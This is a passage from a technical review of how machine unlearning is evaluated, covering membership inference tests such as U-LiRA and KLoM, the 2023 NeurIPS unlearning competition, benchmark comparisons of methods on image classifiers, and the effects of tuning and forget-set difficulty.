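Suppose a feature occurs in ten forgotten examples and no retained ones. With the same totals and penalty as before, the original weight is 0.091 and the retrained weight is zero. Descent-ascent lowers the weight to zero and then keeps lowering it. Stopping at zero would match retraining perfectly, but even without overlap on this feature, the descent-ascent loss doesn't show where to stop. The proof by Melamed and colleagues for nearly orthogonal inputs has the same gap, since its single ascent step works only if someone knows the right step size.

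Conversely, a method that has the targets can still work when the two sets overlap. In the worked example, fine-tuning could pull the output on all 210 examples towards 0.902, and it would converge because both sets have the same target.

Overlap makes not knowing the target loss more damaging. Most ascent methods rely on the target loss being higher than the current loss. In the worked example, the target is 0.406 and the current loss is 0.417, so the developer gets the direction wrong as well as the distance, and no stopping rule can correct the direction.

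When forgotten and retained data overlap, reaching a target average loss may not be enough to match a retrained model. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits and removed one digit at a time. Four gradient-based methods ended with zero accuracy on the forgotten digit and almost the same average loss, between 4.37 and 4.40, but the typical difference between their raw outputs and the retrained model's ranged from 0.009 to 0.509. The retrained models are a weaker standard here because their training continued from the original weights instead of starting from scratch, but the methods clearly produced different outputs at nearly the same loss.

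Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that correlation between the forget and retain sets caused the failures that Georgiev and colleagues observed, and they use the same nine forget sets in their own CIFAR-10 experiments. Overlap may well explain why gradient ascent does so much damage on those sets. But oracle matching succeeded on them with the overlap unchanged, so overlap didn't prevent fine-tuning from working once the targets were known.

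## Testing whether an example's influence is gone

Zhao and colleagues' digit networks had almost the same average loss but very different outputs, so they would have looked equally good on a coarse test. Tests of unlearning range from counting correct answers to comparing hundreds of trained models, and stronger tests often reveal failures that weaker ones miss.

### Accuracy on the forget set

The simplest test counts how many forgotten examples the model still gets right. The target is the score of a model retrained without those examples, so a lower score isn't necessarily better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from a classifier. Retrained models still classified 93.3% of the forgotten images correctly, while sparsity-penalised fine-tuning scored 90.6%. The fine-tuned model also got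 only 92.7% of the retained images right, compared with 98.6% for the retrained models, which suggests that part of the drop was general damage to the model.

Accuracy catches some failures. Three other methods in that experiment still classified more than 98% of the forgotten images correctly, about five points more than the retrained model. But matching the retrained model's accuracy is only weak evidence that the images' influence is gone. Accuracy doesn't measure confidence, and two models can both get 93% right while misclassifying different images.

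### One threshold for all examples

Membership inference uses more of the model's output. To test unlearning, a tester sees the output for an example and guesses whether the model has unlearned that example or never trained on it. Each case comes up half the time, so if unlearning has worked, no strategy should be right more than about 50% of the time.

Kurmanji and colleagues' simple attacker was of this kind. It takes the model's losses on forgotten and unseen examples, fits a logistic regression to half of them, and measures its accuracy on the other half. Because the loss is the only input, the regression amounts to choosing one cut-off for all examples. The test takes little compute because it requires no model other than the unlearned one. Grimes, Abidi and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Gone but Not Forgotten* and found that this was the most common membership test for unlearning.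 Papers reported its results almost exclusively as accuracy or recall, both of which are averages.

A test's average accuracy can hide failures that affect only a few people. Suppose a test identifies two of 200 forgotten photos with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest. Its accuracy is barely above 50%, but the deletion has failed for the owners of those two photos. Grimes and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how many examples a test can identify when it produces very few false positives.

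Using the same cut-off for every example also makes the test weak. A loss of 0.1 may be high for a clear photo of a dog and low for a blurred one. To judge whether 0.1 is suspicious, the tester has to know what loss the photo gets from models that never trained on it.

### U-LiRA: a separate rule for each example

U-LiRA finds this out by training such models. Hayes and colleagues adapted it from LiRA, a membership test that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022. It uses the margin, which for an example whose correct class has probability p is

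margin = log(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.90 gives a margin of 2.2, and 0.99 gives 4.6. To test one example:

1. Draw a random training set that includes the example, and train a model on it.
2. Apply the unlearning method to remove the example, and record the margin on it.
3. Train another model on the same data without the example, and record its margin too.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times, and fit one bell curve to the margins from step 2 and another to those from step 3.
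5. Measure the margin m of the model under test, and calculate

probability of "unlearned" = (height of the unlearned curve at m) / (sum of the heights of both curves at m)

6. Guess "unlearned" if this is above one half, and "never trained on" otherwise.

If the two curves coincide, the probability is one half at every m and the test can only guess.

Running this separately for each image would take far too much computation, so Hayes and colleagues shared models between images. They trained 256 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. From each network they unlearned 40 random sets of 200 images, all from the same class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. They used half of these to fit the curves and tested the other half. For each of the 5,000 images in the class, they used 128 models that had unlearned the image and 128 that had never trained on it.

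Before any unlearning, U-LiRA and the single-cut-off test were both right more than 78% of the time. Sparsity-penalised fine-tuning showed the same gap as SCRUB: the single-cut-off test did little better than guessing, while U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. So both methods removed part of the signal, but much less than the single-cut-off test suggested. The comparison favoured that test, because it could learn its cut-off from the model it was testing, while U-LiRA had to rely on other models. The two tests ranked the methods similarly, so a test that takes little compute may still be of some use for comparing methods.

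Results also differed widely between images, which the average doesn't show. Hayes and colleagues compared each image's U-LiRA membership probability, averaged over 100 models, before and after unlearning. Most methods lowered it for a large share of the forgotten images, but every method raised it for some.

Unlearning also affected images that nobody had asked to remove. SCRUB and sparsity-penalised fine-tuning made more than half of the retained images in the class easier to identify as training data, and NegGrad+ did so for nearly 70%. Hayes and colleagues think this is unsurprising because these methods train further on the retain set and so probably overfit it more.

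The researchers could use only ten PaLM 2 models for each curve. Measured by U-LiRA, the false answers were about as hard to unlearn as the personal details, while the single-cut-off test again made unlearning look much more successful.

### A worked example

Suppose that every forgotten example has the same target: its margins under retrained models follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, written N(2,1). The unlearning method leaves the model too confident on half the examples, whose margins follow N(3,1), and overcorrects on the other half, whose margins follow N(1,1). The correct class has a probability of 0.95 at a margin of 3, 0.88 at 2, and 0.73 at 1.

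The average margin after unlearning is exactly 2, so a test of the average finds nothing wrong.

The best rule with a single cut-off for all examples guesses "unlearned" for any margin above about 3.09. It is right for 86% of the retrained margins but only 24% of the unlearned ones, an average of 55%. It identifies some of the examples that undershot and almost none of those that overshot. Adding a second cut-off, so that the rule guesses "unlearned" for any margin more than 1.09 above or below 2, raises the accuracy to 60%. No other rule that treats all examples alike can do better.

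A per-example test uses each example's own curve. It labels an example that undershot "unlearned" if the value is above 2.5, halfway between the two means, and one that overshot "unlearned" if the value is below 1.5. It is right 69% of the time in both cases.

| Test | This method | Perfect unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 2 | 2 |
| Best single cut-off | 55% | 50% |
| Best rule shared by all examples | 60% | 50% |
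| Best rule for each example | 69% | 50% |

Georgiev and colleagues point out that under (ε, δ)-unlearning, no test's accuracy can exceed ½e^ε + δ, which is 56% when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. A test with 69% accuracy therefore disproves the guarantee, while the single cut-off's 55% is compatible with it. A test that fails to tell the examples apart doesn't prove that the unlearning was good, because the test may have been poor.

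### KLoM: how far apart the margins are

U-LiRA's guess is either yes or no. Some researchers argue that a yes-or-no answer is not enough, as *SMI* (2026) notes in its survey of auditing methods, and that a test should measure how completely a model has forgotten each example. KLoM does something close to this by measuring the distance from retraining on each example. Georgiev and colleagues define it as the KL divergence from the retrained models' margins to the unlearned models' margins:

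KLoM(x) = sum over bins of P(bin) × log(P(bin) / Q(bin))

Here P is the share of retrained models whose margin on example x falls in a given bin, and Q is the share of unlearned models. To calculate it:

1. Train 100 models on the retain set.
2. Train 100 models on the full data, and apply the unlearning method to each.
3. For each example of interest, record all 200 margins and sort each group into a histogram with 20 bins.
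4. Put the two histograms into the formula.

The examples come from the forget set, the retain set and a held-out set, and each example gets its own score. Georgiev and colleagues mostly report the 95th percentile of the scores in each set, so a method can't get a good score by doing well only on typical examples.

For two bell curves with the same standard deviation, the KL divergence has a simple form:

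KL = (difference between the means)² / (2 × variance)

In the worked example the means differ by 1 and the variance is 1, so KLoM is 0.5 for every example. The difference in means is squared, so overshooting and undershooting by the same amount give the same score and can't cancel. Pooling the margins of all the examples before comparing them would give only about 0.13.

KLoM is looser than the formal definition of unlearning because it averages the logarithm of P/Q, while the (ε, δ) definition limits how large that ratio can get, with an allowance of δ. In the example, where KLoM is 0.5, the margins meet the definition for ε = 1 only if δ is at least 0.13.

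### Why a network that guesses can pass

In step 3 of U-LiRA, the model that never trained on the example is a retrained one. The version with shared models instead uses a model that has unlearned some other set of images. This saves a great deal of retraining, but it changes the test, which now compares forgotten examples with unseen ones when both are run through an unlearned model.

If an unlearning method ruins the network so that it gives every class in a ten-class task a probability of 10%, the margin is log(0.1/0.9) = −2.2 on every image, forgotten or unseen. The tester can't tell the two groups apart and is right 50% of the time, which is a perfect score for the unlearning method. Georgiev and colleagues work through a similar case in which every margin is 7. The test labels every image "unlearned", so it is right about the forgotten images and wrong about the unseen ones.

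In experiments by Hayes and colleagues, gradient ascent with too high a learning rate reached a nearly perfect U-LiRA score, but the model's accuracy on held-out images fell by 20%. A U-LiRA score therefore means little unless researchers report accuracy beside it. Hayes and colleagues accounted for accuracy indirectly, by discarding runs that failed each method's own criteria for success.

KLoM compares the ruined network's margins with those of retrained networks. The retrained networks' margins are around 2 and the ruined network's are all −2.2, so the histograms hardly overlap. The score would be between about 9 and 11, depending on the bins, which is close to the maximum of about 12. The scores on the retained and held-out images would also be bad.

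Rinberg, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) add in *Data-Unlearn-Bench* that U-LiRA's random forget sets can hide the combined effect of deleting particular examples. If someone has uploaded ten nearly identical photos, deleting one changes the retrained model very little, but deleting all ten may change it a lot. A random forget set will rarely contain all ten. KLoM fixes the forget set in advance, so it can test the deletion of all ten.

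U-LiRA still has one advantage over KLoM in that it scores each unlearned model separately before averaging. KLoM evaluates a method over 100 runs, so it can't show whether the one model a developer plans to release came from a good or bad run.

### What the strong tests cost and what they depend on

Both tests need far more computation than the unlearning they evaluate. Hayes and colleagues ran unlearning 10,240 times to test a single method. Grimes and colleagues counted more than 2.5 million runs for the version of the test that Kurmanji and colleagues used. Georgiev and colleagues used 2,000 runs. KLoM needs only 100 unlearning runs, but also 100 retrained models for every forget set.

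Reusing models reduces the computation needed. The retrained models don't depend on the unlearning method, so Rinberg and colleagues published more than 100 of them for each of ten forget sets from CIFAR-10 and three from Living-17, along with the models trained on the full data. Anyone testing a new method on those forget sets and networks only has to run the unlearning, but any other deletion request needs its own retrained models. Grimes and colleagues recommend a version of LiRA that needs no new models for each question and only one unlearning run. It is weaker than the full test but much stronger than a single cut-off.

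Retraining a large language model even once is usually impractical. Hayes and colleagues could run U-LiRA on PaLM 2 because they unlearned only examples from a short fine-tuning run and could retrain by repeating that run. Rinberg and colleagues propose extending KLoM to text by computing a margin for each token, given the correct text before it, and averaging the scores over the passage. This still requires many retrained models.

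The results also depend on how the tests fit curves to the margins. U-LiRA fits bell curves, but the margins may not follow a bell curve after unlearning. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the unlearned margins formed two separate clumps with almost the same mean and variance as the single clump for unseen examples. The fitted bell curves were nearly identical, so U-LiRA was right 58% of the time. A method that followed the data's actual shape was right nearly 80% of the time. For one real CIFAR-10 image, switching to that method raised the accuracy from 50.1% to 55.6%.

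KLoM's histograms avoid this assumption, but the score depends on the choice of bins. Georgiev and colleagues limit margins to between −100 and 100. If 20 equal bins covered that range, each would be 10 wide, and the undershooting and overshooting examples above would score only 0.04 and 0.10 instead of 0.5. Bins fitted closely to the margins would do better. With 100 models in each group, chance also adds to the score. A single retrained model in a bin that contains no unlearned model adds about 0.07, so even a second batch of retrained models, compared with the first, would not score exactly zero. Rinberg and colleagues compared scores for different numbers of models and concluded that 100 is enough for a reliable evaluation.

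Both tests measure only the margin. Two models can give the right class the same probability and still divide the remaining probability differently among the wrong classes. The margin also can't show whether the weights still hold the information, so some researchers use relearning tests.

Finally, the reference models reflect a particular way of training. Hayes and colleagues trained their networks on half the usual data without augmentation, and the networks classified only about 73% of test images correctly. Such networks memorise a lot, which makes it easier for a membership test to detect training examples. A model that memorises less would probably be harder to test and would also have less to forget. An outside auditor may not know the training recipe and would then have to guess it to build reference models.

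The number of possible answers also matters, since an example may be forgotten, unseen or still retained after unlearning. When Hayes and colleagues used U-LiRA to distinguish all three, its accuracy didn't fall, because the retained images were easy to recognise. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) runs a three-way test on a small language model, Pythia-70m, with one rule for all examples. On one dataset, the test's overall F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 74% for retraining, 69% for gradient ascent and 71% for NPO.

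Retraining had the highest score even though a retrained model has learned nothing from the forgotten examples, so a high score on such a test does not by itself show that unlearning failed. Similarly, attackers who can query the model both before and after the deletion can look for examples on which the output changed. Grimes and colleagues cite earlier work in which this often succeeded even when the owner had fully retrained the model.

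### Testing a group of examples without retraining

Zhang, Li and colleagues designed a test that needs no retrained or shadow models. It asks whether a whole group of forgotten examples looks more like training data or like unseen data:

1. Take a group of forgotten examples, such as 1,000 images, and record the network's internal activations on each.
2. Split the group at random into two halves, and pair each image in one half with an image in the other.
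3. Calculate the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence between the paired activations.
4. Shuffle the pairs 200 times to get 200 values.
5. Do the same for a group of images known to be in the retain set and for a group the network never trained on.
6. See which of these two groups has values closer to those of the forgotten group.

Zhang and colleagues reason that images used to train the same network influence each other's outputs through its weights, so their activations should be more dependent. However, because the pairing is random, the average HSIC over all possible shuffles depends only on how similar the activations within each half are to one another. A simpler explanation may therefore be that the network spreads the activations of its training images further apart than those of new images. This is still a usable signal, but it is weaker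 evidence of dependence between images than the name suggests.

The researchers first checked the test on retrained models, where the right answer is known. They used four image datasets and two kinds of network, with five retrained models for each combination. When ResNet-18, a common image classifier, was retrained without a tenth of CIFAR-10, the test distinguished retained groups from forgotten ones with an F1 score of 0.88 for groups of 400 images and 0.97 for groups of 2,000. For a simpler network trained on photos of house numbers, the scores were only 0.50 and 0.73. The test also works poorly early in training. On CIFAR-10 with groups of 1,000, ResNet-18's score was 0.69 after a tenth of the training and 0.95 after 80% of it.

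They then applied it to unlearned models. A standard membership test gave a score of about 0.3 for retraining and for three of the four unlearning methods, so it couldn't distinguish them. The new test classified 87% of the forgotten groups as unseen after retraining, 84% after random relabelling and 3% after a method called Unroll, which had left accuracy on the forgotten images at 99.2%. The result for Unroll is more convincing than the one for random relabelling, because a group can be classified as unseen even if the model treats many of its images differently from a retrained model. Fan and colleagues found that relabelled models were far less confident than retrained ones on many forgotten images.

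After sparsity-penalised fine-tuning, the test achieved an F1 score of only 0.62 on groups whose status was known, so its result for that method means little. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that general damage to a network may look like unlearning, and that results depend on the choice of reference images and a setting in the HSIC calculation. The test is also unsuited to most individual requests, because few people have hundreds of photos in a training set, and one person's photos are not a random sample.

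### Deletions that outputs do not show

All these tests assume that deleting an example leaves a detectable trace. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, checked this with 502 models trained on photos of pets and aircraft. They left out single photos, retrained, and tried to detect each deletion while limiting false alarms to 5%. They failed to detect many of the deletions, even though retraining had certainly removed the photo's influence.

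Some deletions became detectable when the researchers looked inside the network. The pet classifier represents each photo by 512 numbers, but its final layer uses only 36 directions in that space to distinguish 37 breeds, so changes in the other directions can't affect which breed it predicts. For 7.8% of the deleted photos, the test detected the deletion only when it used some of those other directions. Some of these detections may be due to chance, because the researchers retrained only one model per photo and tested several sets of directions.

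If retraining without a photo doesn't visibly change the output on it, a model that has unlearned nothing passes any output test on that photo. This pass is correct if the standard is matching the retrained model's outputs, but it isn't evidence that the unlearning method did anything.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how many different deletions one set of measurements can tell apart. Suppose a tester summarises each deletion by d numbers and gives each of n possible deletions its own linear score. The score must be at least a when that deletion has taken place and no larger than b in size when another one has. Writing ρ for b/a, they show that

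d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ²)

To prove this, we put all the scores in an n × n table, with a row for each actual deletion and a column for each score, and scale every column so that the diagonal entries are 1. The other entries are then at most ρ in size. For any such table, the square of the diagonal's sum is at most the table's rank times the sum of all its squared entries. The diagonal sums to n, the squares sum to at most n + n(n − 1)ρ², and the rank can't exceed d, which gives the result.

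For 256 possible deletions and ρ = 0.1, the tester needs at least 73 numbers. If ρ stays fixed below one half, a second bound shows that this minimum grows with the logarithm of n. Both bounds apply only to linear scores, and having enough numbers doesn't guarantee the test will work.

Luo and colleagues tested the effect on a small artificial task. A network learns a list of colour and shape pairs, such as "red triangle", in which each of 16 colours occurs once with each of 16 shapes. The researchers delete one pair, retrain, and draw 1,020 random pairs from the new model. A deletion counts as covered if the test detects it at least 90% of the time and raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time after any other deletion.

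Counting colours and shapes separately covered none of the 256 deletions, because removing the red triangle makes red slightly rarer, but so does removing the red circle. Counting colour-shape pairs in the same samples covered all 256. The decision rule also mattered. With 8,192 samples, a rule that flagged any pair whose frequency fell below a cut-off covered no deletions because it raised too many false alarms, while a rule that flagged only pairs that never appeared still covered them all.

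The researchers then used pair counts to test approximate unlearning. The best method covered 98% of deletions when there were 16 pairs, 29% with 64 and 17% with 256. Plain gradient ascent and NPO always suppressed the requested pair but covered no deletions, because they disturbed the other pairs so much that the test also reported unrequested deletions. The abstract's conclusion that only retraining covers every deletion is true only of the short runs of about 80 steps. After 800 steps, five of 28 configurations covered all 256 deletions. Retraining also took 800 steps, so these configurations saved no computation on this task.

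When a request covers several examples, a partial deletion may pass a test for complete deletion. In the 16-pair version, Luo and colleagues looked for the best possible linear score for each request to delete two pairs, scaled so that complete deletion gives 100%. When they compared the requested deletion only with deletions of two unrelated pairs, the score could stay within 14% for all of them. When they also included deletions of one requested pair and one other, every possible linear score gave at least one wrong deletion 43% or more.

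## Image classifiers: how results vary with data and settings

An unlearning method is reliable if the model it produces stays close to one retrained without the forget set, even when the forget set, dataset, network architecture and random seed change. The developer must have fixed the method's settings in advance. One good result isn't enough to show reliability, so image classifiers are useful for testing it because researchers can retrain them hundreds of times.

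### The 2023 competition

In autumn 2023 the machine learning conference NeurIPS held an unlearning competition, which drew 1,121 teams and 1,923 submissions. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues analysed the results in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024). The competition used a ResNet-18 network trained to sort photos of faces into ten age groups. The task imitated requests from some of the people pictured to delete all their photos, which made up about 2% of the training data. Contestants submitted code without seeing the photos or the networks, and the code had to finish in roughly a fifth of the time retraining takes.

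The organisers ran each entry 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained networks, one forgotten photo at a time. For each photo they tried many simple rules for guessing, from a network's confidence in the right answer, whether it was unlearned or retrained. Suppose a rule mistakes a share a of the retrained networks for unlearned ones, and a share b of the unlearned networks for retrained ones. These two error rates give an estimate of the ε in the formal definition of unlearning:

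ε = the larger of log((1 − δ − a) / b) and log((1 − δ − b) / a)

The organisers kept the highest ε that any rule reached, and the photo earned

points = 2 / 2ⁿ, where n is ε / 0.5 rounded down

With δ close to zero, a rule that errs 30% of the time in both directions gives an ε of 0.85, which is worth 1 point. A rule that errs only 10% of the time gives 2.2, worth 0.125 points. The last step brings in accuracy:

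final score = average points × (retain accuracy / retrained model's retain accuracy) × (test accuracy / retrained model's test accuracy)

An entry with 90% of the retrained model's accuracy on both sets therefore loses 19% of its points.

Most of the leading entries damage the network and then repair it with ordinary training on the retain set. The runner-up, later called Masked Small Gradients, computes a gradient that combines descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set. It assigns new random values to the 30% of convolutional weights with the smallest gradients, then trains on the retain set while the other convolutional weights learn at a tenth of the normal rate. The fourth-placed entry resets 99% of the weights. The winner, Forget-Contrast-Strengthen, first pushes predictions on the forgotten photos towards equal probabilities. It then trains on the contrast between forgotten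 and retained photos, alternating this with ordinary training on the retained ones.

At least four of the seven entries that Triantafillou and colleagues analysed never use the forget set, which may partly explain why they work well. Resetting or scrambling weights removes some of what the network memorised about every photo, and the repair phase restores only what the retain set supports. Since no term in the loss depends on the forgotten photos, a longer run doesn't keep raising the loss on them. These methods lose some accuracy, and their repair phase can take a good part of the time that retraining would.

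### Did the competition show progress?

Triantafillou and colleagues think the competition improved on earlier methods. They reran seven of the top eight entries, leaving out the fifth because they couldn't reproduce it. They used a new split of the data and 1,024 networks in each group. Several entries beat NegGrad+, SCRUB, random relabelling, SalUn and sparsity-penalised fine-tuning on forgetting alone and on the final score. The comparison was fair to the older methods in one respect, because the researchers tried 15 or 27 combinations of settings for each and kept the one with the highest final score.

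The contestants still had an advantage, because they had spent up to eleven weeks improving their code against a public leaderboard that used the same score and the same collection of faces. The organisers kept their guessing rules secret and based the final ranking on a new split, which would have penalised entries tuned to particular photos but not those tuned to the dataset. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that the older methods may have been designed for other measures.

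The researchers also tested the methods on a second task, recognising 62 kinds of handwritten characters, in which the model had to forget the work of some of the writers. They made this dataset the same size as the first, which contained faces, to give the old settings a good chance of working. They ran each method once with its settings from the face dataset and then again with light tuning, usually trying 27 combinations near the old ones. Some of the leading competition entries still beat the older methods, but others didn't, and random relabelling outperformed several of the leading entries. When each method used its old settings, the entry that resets 99% of the weights was by far the best. This entry also had the best forgetting score on the face dataset, though its score fell more than any other entry's when accuracy was included. The researchers found no good settings for the competition's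 winner among the 27 combinations they tried.

At least one simple method worked on two datasets without retuning, which is unusual in this field. However, both tests used ResNet-18 and forget sets of only a few hundred images.

### Eighteen methods on five datasets

Cadet and colleagues tested seven of the competition's leading entries and eleven other methods on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and UTKFace, which contains faces sorted into five age groups. They trained ResNet-18 on all five datasets and TinyViT, a small vision transformer, on all but the faces. For each of the nine combinations of dataset and network, the forget set was a random tenth of the training images, and every method started from ten original networks trained with different random seeds.

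They ranked the methods on two measures. The first is the sum of the gaps between the unlearned and retrained networks' accuracies on the retain, forget and test sets, each divided by the retrained network's accuracy. The second is how close a membership test that applies one rule to all images comes to guessing. On each measure, a clustering algorithm sorted the methods into best, average and worst groups. The table gives each method's accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and the number of combinations, out of nine, in which it was in the best group.

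| Model | Retain set | Forget set | Test set | Best group, accuracy | Best group, membership test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100% | 55% | 55% | – | – |
| Original | 98% | 98% | 56% | – | – |
| Masked Small Gradients | 91% | 38% | 38% | 8 | 9 |
| Retain-set fine-tuning | 98% | 55% | 54% | 8 | 6 |
| Convolution Transpose | 99% | 53% | 53% | 7 | 9 |
| SalUn | 98% | 49% | 51% | 6 | 6 |
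| Forget-Contrast-Strengthen | 98% | 54% | 55% | 6 | 5 |
| Random relabelling | 100% | 55% | 52% | 5 | 6 |
| NegGrad+ | 89% | 59% | 49% | 5 | 5 |
| SCRUB | 97% | 50% | 53% | 4 | 5 |
| Incompetent teacher | 98% | 68% | 54% | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient ascent | 34% | 33% | 24% | 0 | 0 |

On CIFAR-100, which has the largest gap between training and test accuracy and so the most to forget, four methods came within three percentage points of the retrained network's accuracy on all three sets. They took between a twelfth and a third as long as retraining.

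Convolution Transpose has perhaps the best record. It was the competition's fifth-placed entry, which Triantafillou and colleagues had left out. It swaps the rows and columns of the weights in the convolutional layers and then trains on the retain set. On ResNet-18 it was on average 10.6 times as fast as retraining, compared with 5.7 for retain-set fine-tuning and 5.3 for Masked Small Gradients. On CIFAR-10, Convolution Transpose and Masked Small Gradients also withstood U-LiRA, the stronger test, which uses a separate rule for each image.

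Cadet and colleagues recommend Masked Small Gradients as the most consistent method, but it did poorly on CIFAR-100. The network it produced classified only 38% of the forgotten photos correctly, 17 percentage points below the retrained network. It still got a perfect score on the membership test, because it was just as inaccurate on the test photos.

A count of best-group results can hide such a failure, and also gives easy tasks as much weight as hard ones. On the handwritten digits, the original networks were almost the same as the retrained ones before any unlearning, and the membership test identified the forgotten images only 51% of the time. Two of the nine combinations are therefore very weak tests of forgetting.

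SCRUB's results varied a lot with the dataset and the network. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it classified 85% of both the forgotten and the test images correctly, two points below the retrained network on each. On the faces, its accuracy on the retain set fell to 80%, compared with 100% for the retrained network. On the digits, it worked well with TinyViT but failed to produce ten usable ResNet-18 networks.

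Cadet and colleagues used the retrained network's accuracy to choose new settings for every combination. Their results therefore show that a method can work on many datasets when it is retuned each time, which is a weaker finding than success with settings fixed in advance.

### Sometimes worse than doing nothing

Georgiev and colleagues compared gradient ascent, retain-set fine-tuning and SCRUB with the original model before any unlearning. They used KLoM, which measures how far each image's margins are from those of retrained networks. These older methods often did worse overall than the original model.

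The "overall" score is the average of three scores, which measure how far a model is from the retrained one on forgotten, retained and unseen images. The original model is far from the retrained one on the forgotten images but close to it on most others. Suppose it scores 6 on the forgotten images and 0 on the other two sets, for an average of 2. A method that lowers the first score to 3 but raises each of the others to 2 has an average of 2.3, which is worse than the original model's, even though the method removed some of the forgotten images' influence.

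Whether that verdict is fair depends on the purpose. A person who asked for deletion might prefer the second model, but the company that has to use it would not. Both models fail by the formal definition because neither resembles a retrained model. The comparison shows that the methods often did more harm than good when all images are counted, but it doesn't imply that they forgot nothing.

The result also differs from that of the larger benchmark, where retain-set fine-tuning did well. Georgiev and colleagues scored each set by its 95th percentile and included forget sets of similar images, whereas Cadet and colleagues mostly compared averages and used only random forget sets.

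### Choosing the settings after seeing the result

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues ran gradient ascent and a descent-ascent method on CIFAR-10 over a grid of settings, and plotted the KLoM scores of every run instead of only the best. Most runs either left the network nearly unchanged or broke it.

With a forget set of just ten random images, however, some runs of plain gradient ascent seemed to succeed, lowering the score on the forgotten images without breaking the network. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this an illusion, because it took the right learning rate and stopping point, and those runs could be identified only by comparing them with retrained networks.

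A poor method can look good when researchers try many settings on a small forget set. Suppose that at any point in any run, each forgotten image has a 70% chance of being acceptably close to its target, independently of the others. With ten forgotten images, the probability that all are close at once is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, so a researcher who looks at 100 combinations of settings and stopping times will find about three that work. With 100 forgotten images, the probability is 0.7¹⁰⁰, about 3 in 10¹⁶, and no realistic search will find a combination that works. Real images don't move independently, so these figures are only illustrative.

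Choosing settings after seeing the results causes two problems. The reported result is too optimistic, because the winning run may have been lucky on that forget set. The choice also requires the retrained model, which a developer who needs unlearning doesn't have. Testing the chosen settings on a new forget set fixes the first problem. The second remains unless settings chosen once, using a lot of compute, keep working for later requests. Triantafillou and colleagues likewise argue that a method saves nothing if evaluating each use takes more compute than retraining, and that spreading the evaluation over many requests makes sense only if performance doesn't change unexpectedly from one to the next.

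### Failures of the method and failures of tuning

A method may do badly in a benchmark because it is weak or because the researchers missed the right settings. One way to tell is to let the search for settings use information that a developer wouldn't have. If even that search finds nothing that works, the method is probably weak, at least within the range of settings covered.

Gradient ascent fails this check. Cadet and colleagues tried 300 combinations of settings for it on each pair of dataset and network, and chose among them with knowledge of the retrained model's accuracy. It never reached the best group on either measure. NegGrad+, which adds training on the retain set, reached the best group on both measures for five of the nine pairs. Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the weights according to their estimated importance, did not produce a full set of usable networks for any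 of the nine.

The competition's winning method failed on handwritten characters after a search of 27 combinations of settings, but after a search of 300 it came closer to the retrained accuracies on CIFAR-100 than any other method. It may have failed on the characters only because the search was too narrow. Cadet and colleagues still found it less reliable than some lower-placed entries. With ResNet-18 on UTKFace, it classified 90% of the retained faces and 70% of the test faces correctly, while the retrained network got 100% and 76%.

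Retain-set fine-tuning shows how much tuning can change a method's ranking. It had the lowest forgetting score in Triantafillou and colleagues' comparison of competition methods, where it correctly classified 93.6% of the faces it was meant to forget, compared with 85.6% for retrained networks. In Cadet and colleagues' larger benchmark, it was among the best methods. The competition version made a single pass through the retain set, while Cadet and colleagues tuned the number of passes, and their runs took, on average, nearly a fifth as long as retraining. The two studies also used different tests, so the length of training may not explain the whole difference.

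The difference between a method that never works and one that works only with settings nobody can identify in advance matters less to a developer than to a researcher, because the developer can't use either.

### What makes a forget set hard

The difficulty of unlearning also depends on which images must be forgotten. In experiments by Mavrothalassitis and colleagues, the hardest forget set consisted of images with an especially strong influence on the network's predictions, and no run showed any sign of unlearning them. On a random forget set, some runs of plain ascent improved the score on the forgotten images but seriously damaged the network.

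A third set contained images that influence the network in a similar way. On this set, some descent-ascent runs improved the forget score without breaking the network, but they needed about 25% of the computation of full retraining to remove about 100 images (0.2% of the data).

Memorisation is one reason for these differences. A network has memorised an image if it classifies it correctly only because the image was in the training data. Removing such an image should change the prediction greatly, so the network starts far from its target. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* identified memorisation and overlap with the retain set as the two main factors that make unlearning harder.

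*When unlearning is free* (2025) used images with little influence to cut the running time of the competition's top three methods by up to 50% while keeping their results competitive.

Images also affect one another, so memorisation of single images doesn't fully explain the results. Georgiev and colleagues tried to predict a retrained network's outputs from estimates of how much each training image affects the output for each image. For a random forget set, their predictions were just as good when they ignored the forgotten images' effects on one another and counted only each image's effect on its own output. For a set of similar images, this simplification made the predictions clearly worse, especially for the images that were hardest to predict, and no overall rescaling could make up for the loss. The effect of deleting 100 similar dog images therefore can't be worked out by treating each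 deletion separately, because each image also helped the network recognise the others.

Some images may look harder to forget than they are. Cadet and colleagues found CIFAR-100 images that the simple membership test identified as part of the forget set for all ten seeds under 13 of the 18 methods. But the test also identified 10% of the forget set for all ten retrained networks, which had never trained on those images, so part of the apparent difficulty must come from the test.

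### Poisoned data

Unlearning poisoned training data requires a different test, because the harm appears on images outside the forget set. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, a small patch on a new image triggered the false answer. A membership test checks only how the network responds to the poisoned training images, so a network could pass it and still give the false answer whenever the patch appears.

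Pawelczyk and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in practice, unlearning methods can pass privacy tests and still leave the effect of the poisoned data in place. A developer who wants to repair a model therefore has to test for the fault directly.

### Requests from real people

Most of these benchmarks delete one set of images once, often chosen at random. Cadet and colleagues believe random deletion can represent real requests to an image classification service, though they acknowledge they didn't test repeated deletion or especially difficult data. Cianfarani and Cohen disagree, because they expect requests to depend on what people want, whom they know and what their data contain.

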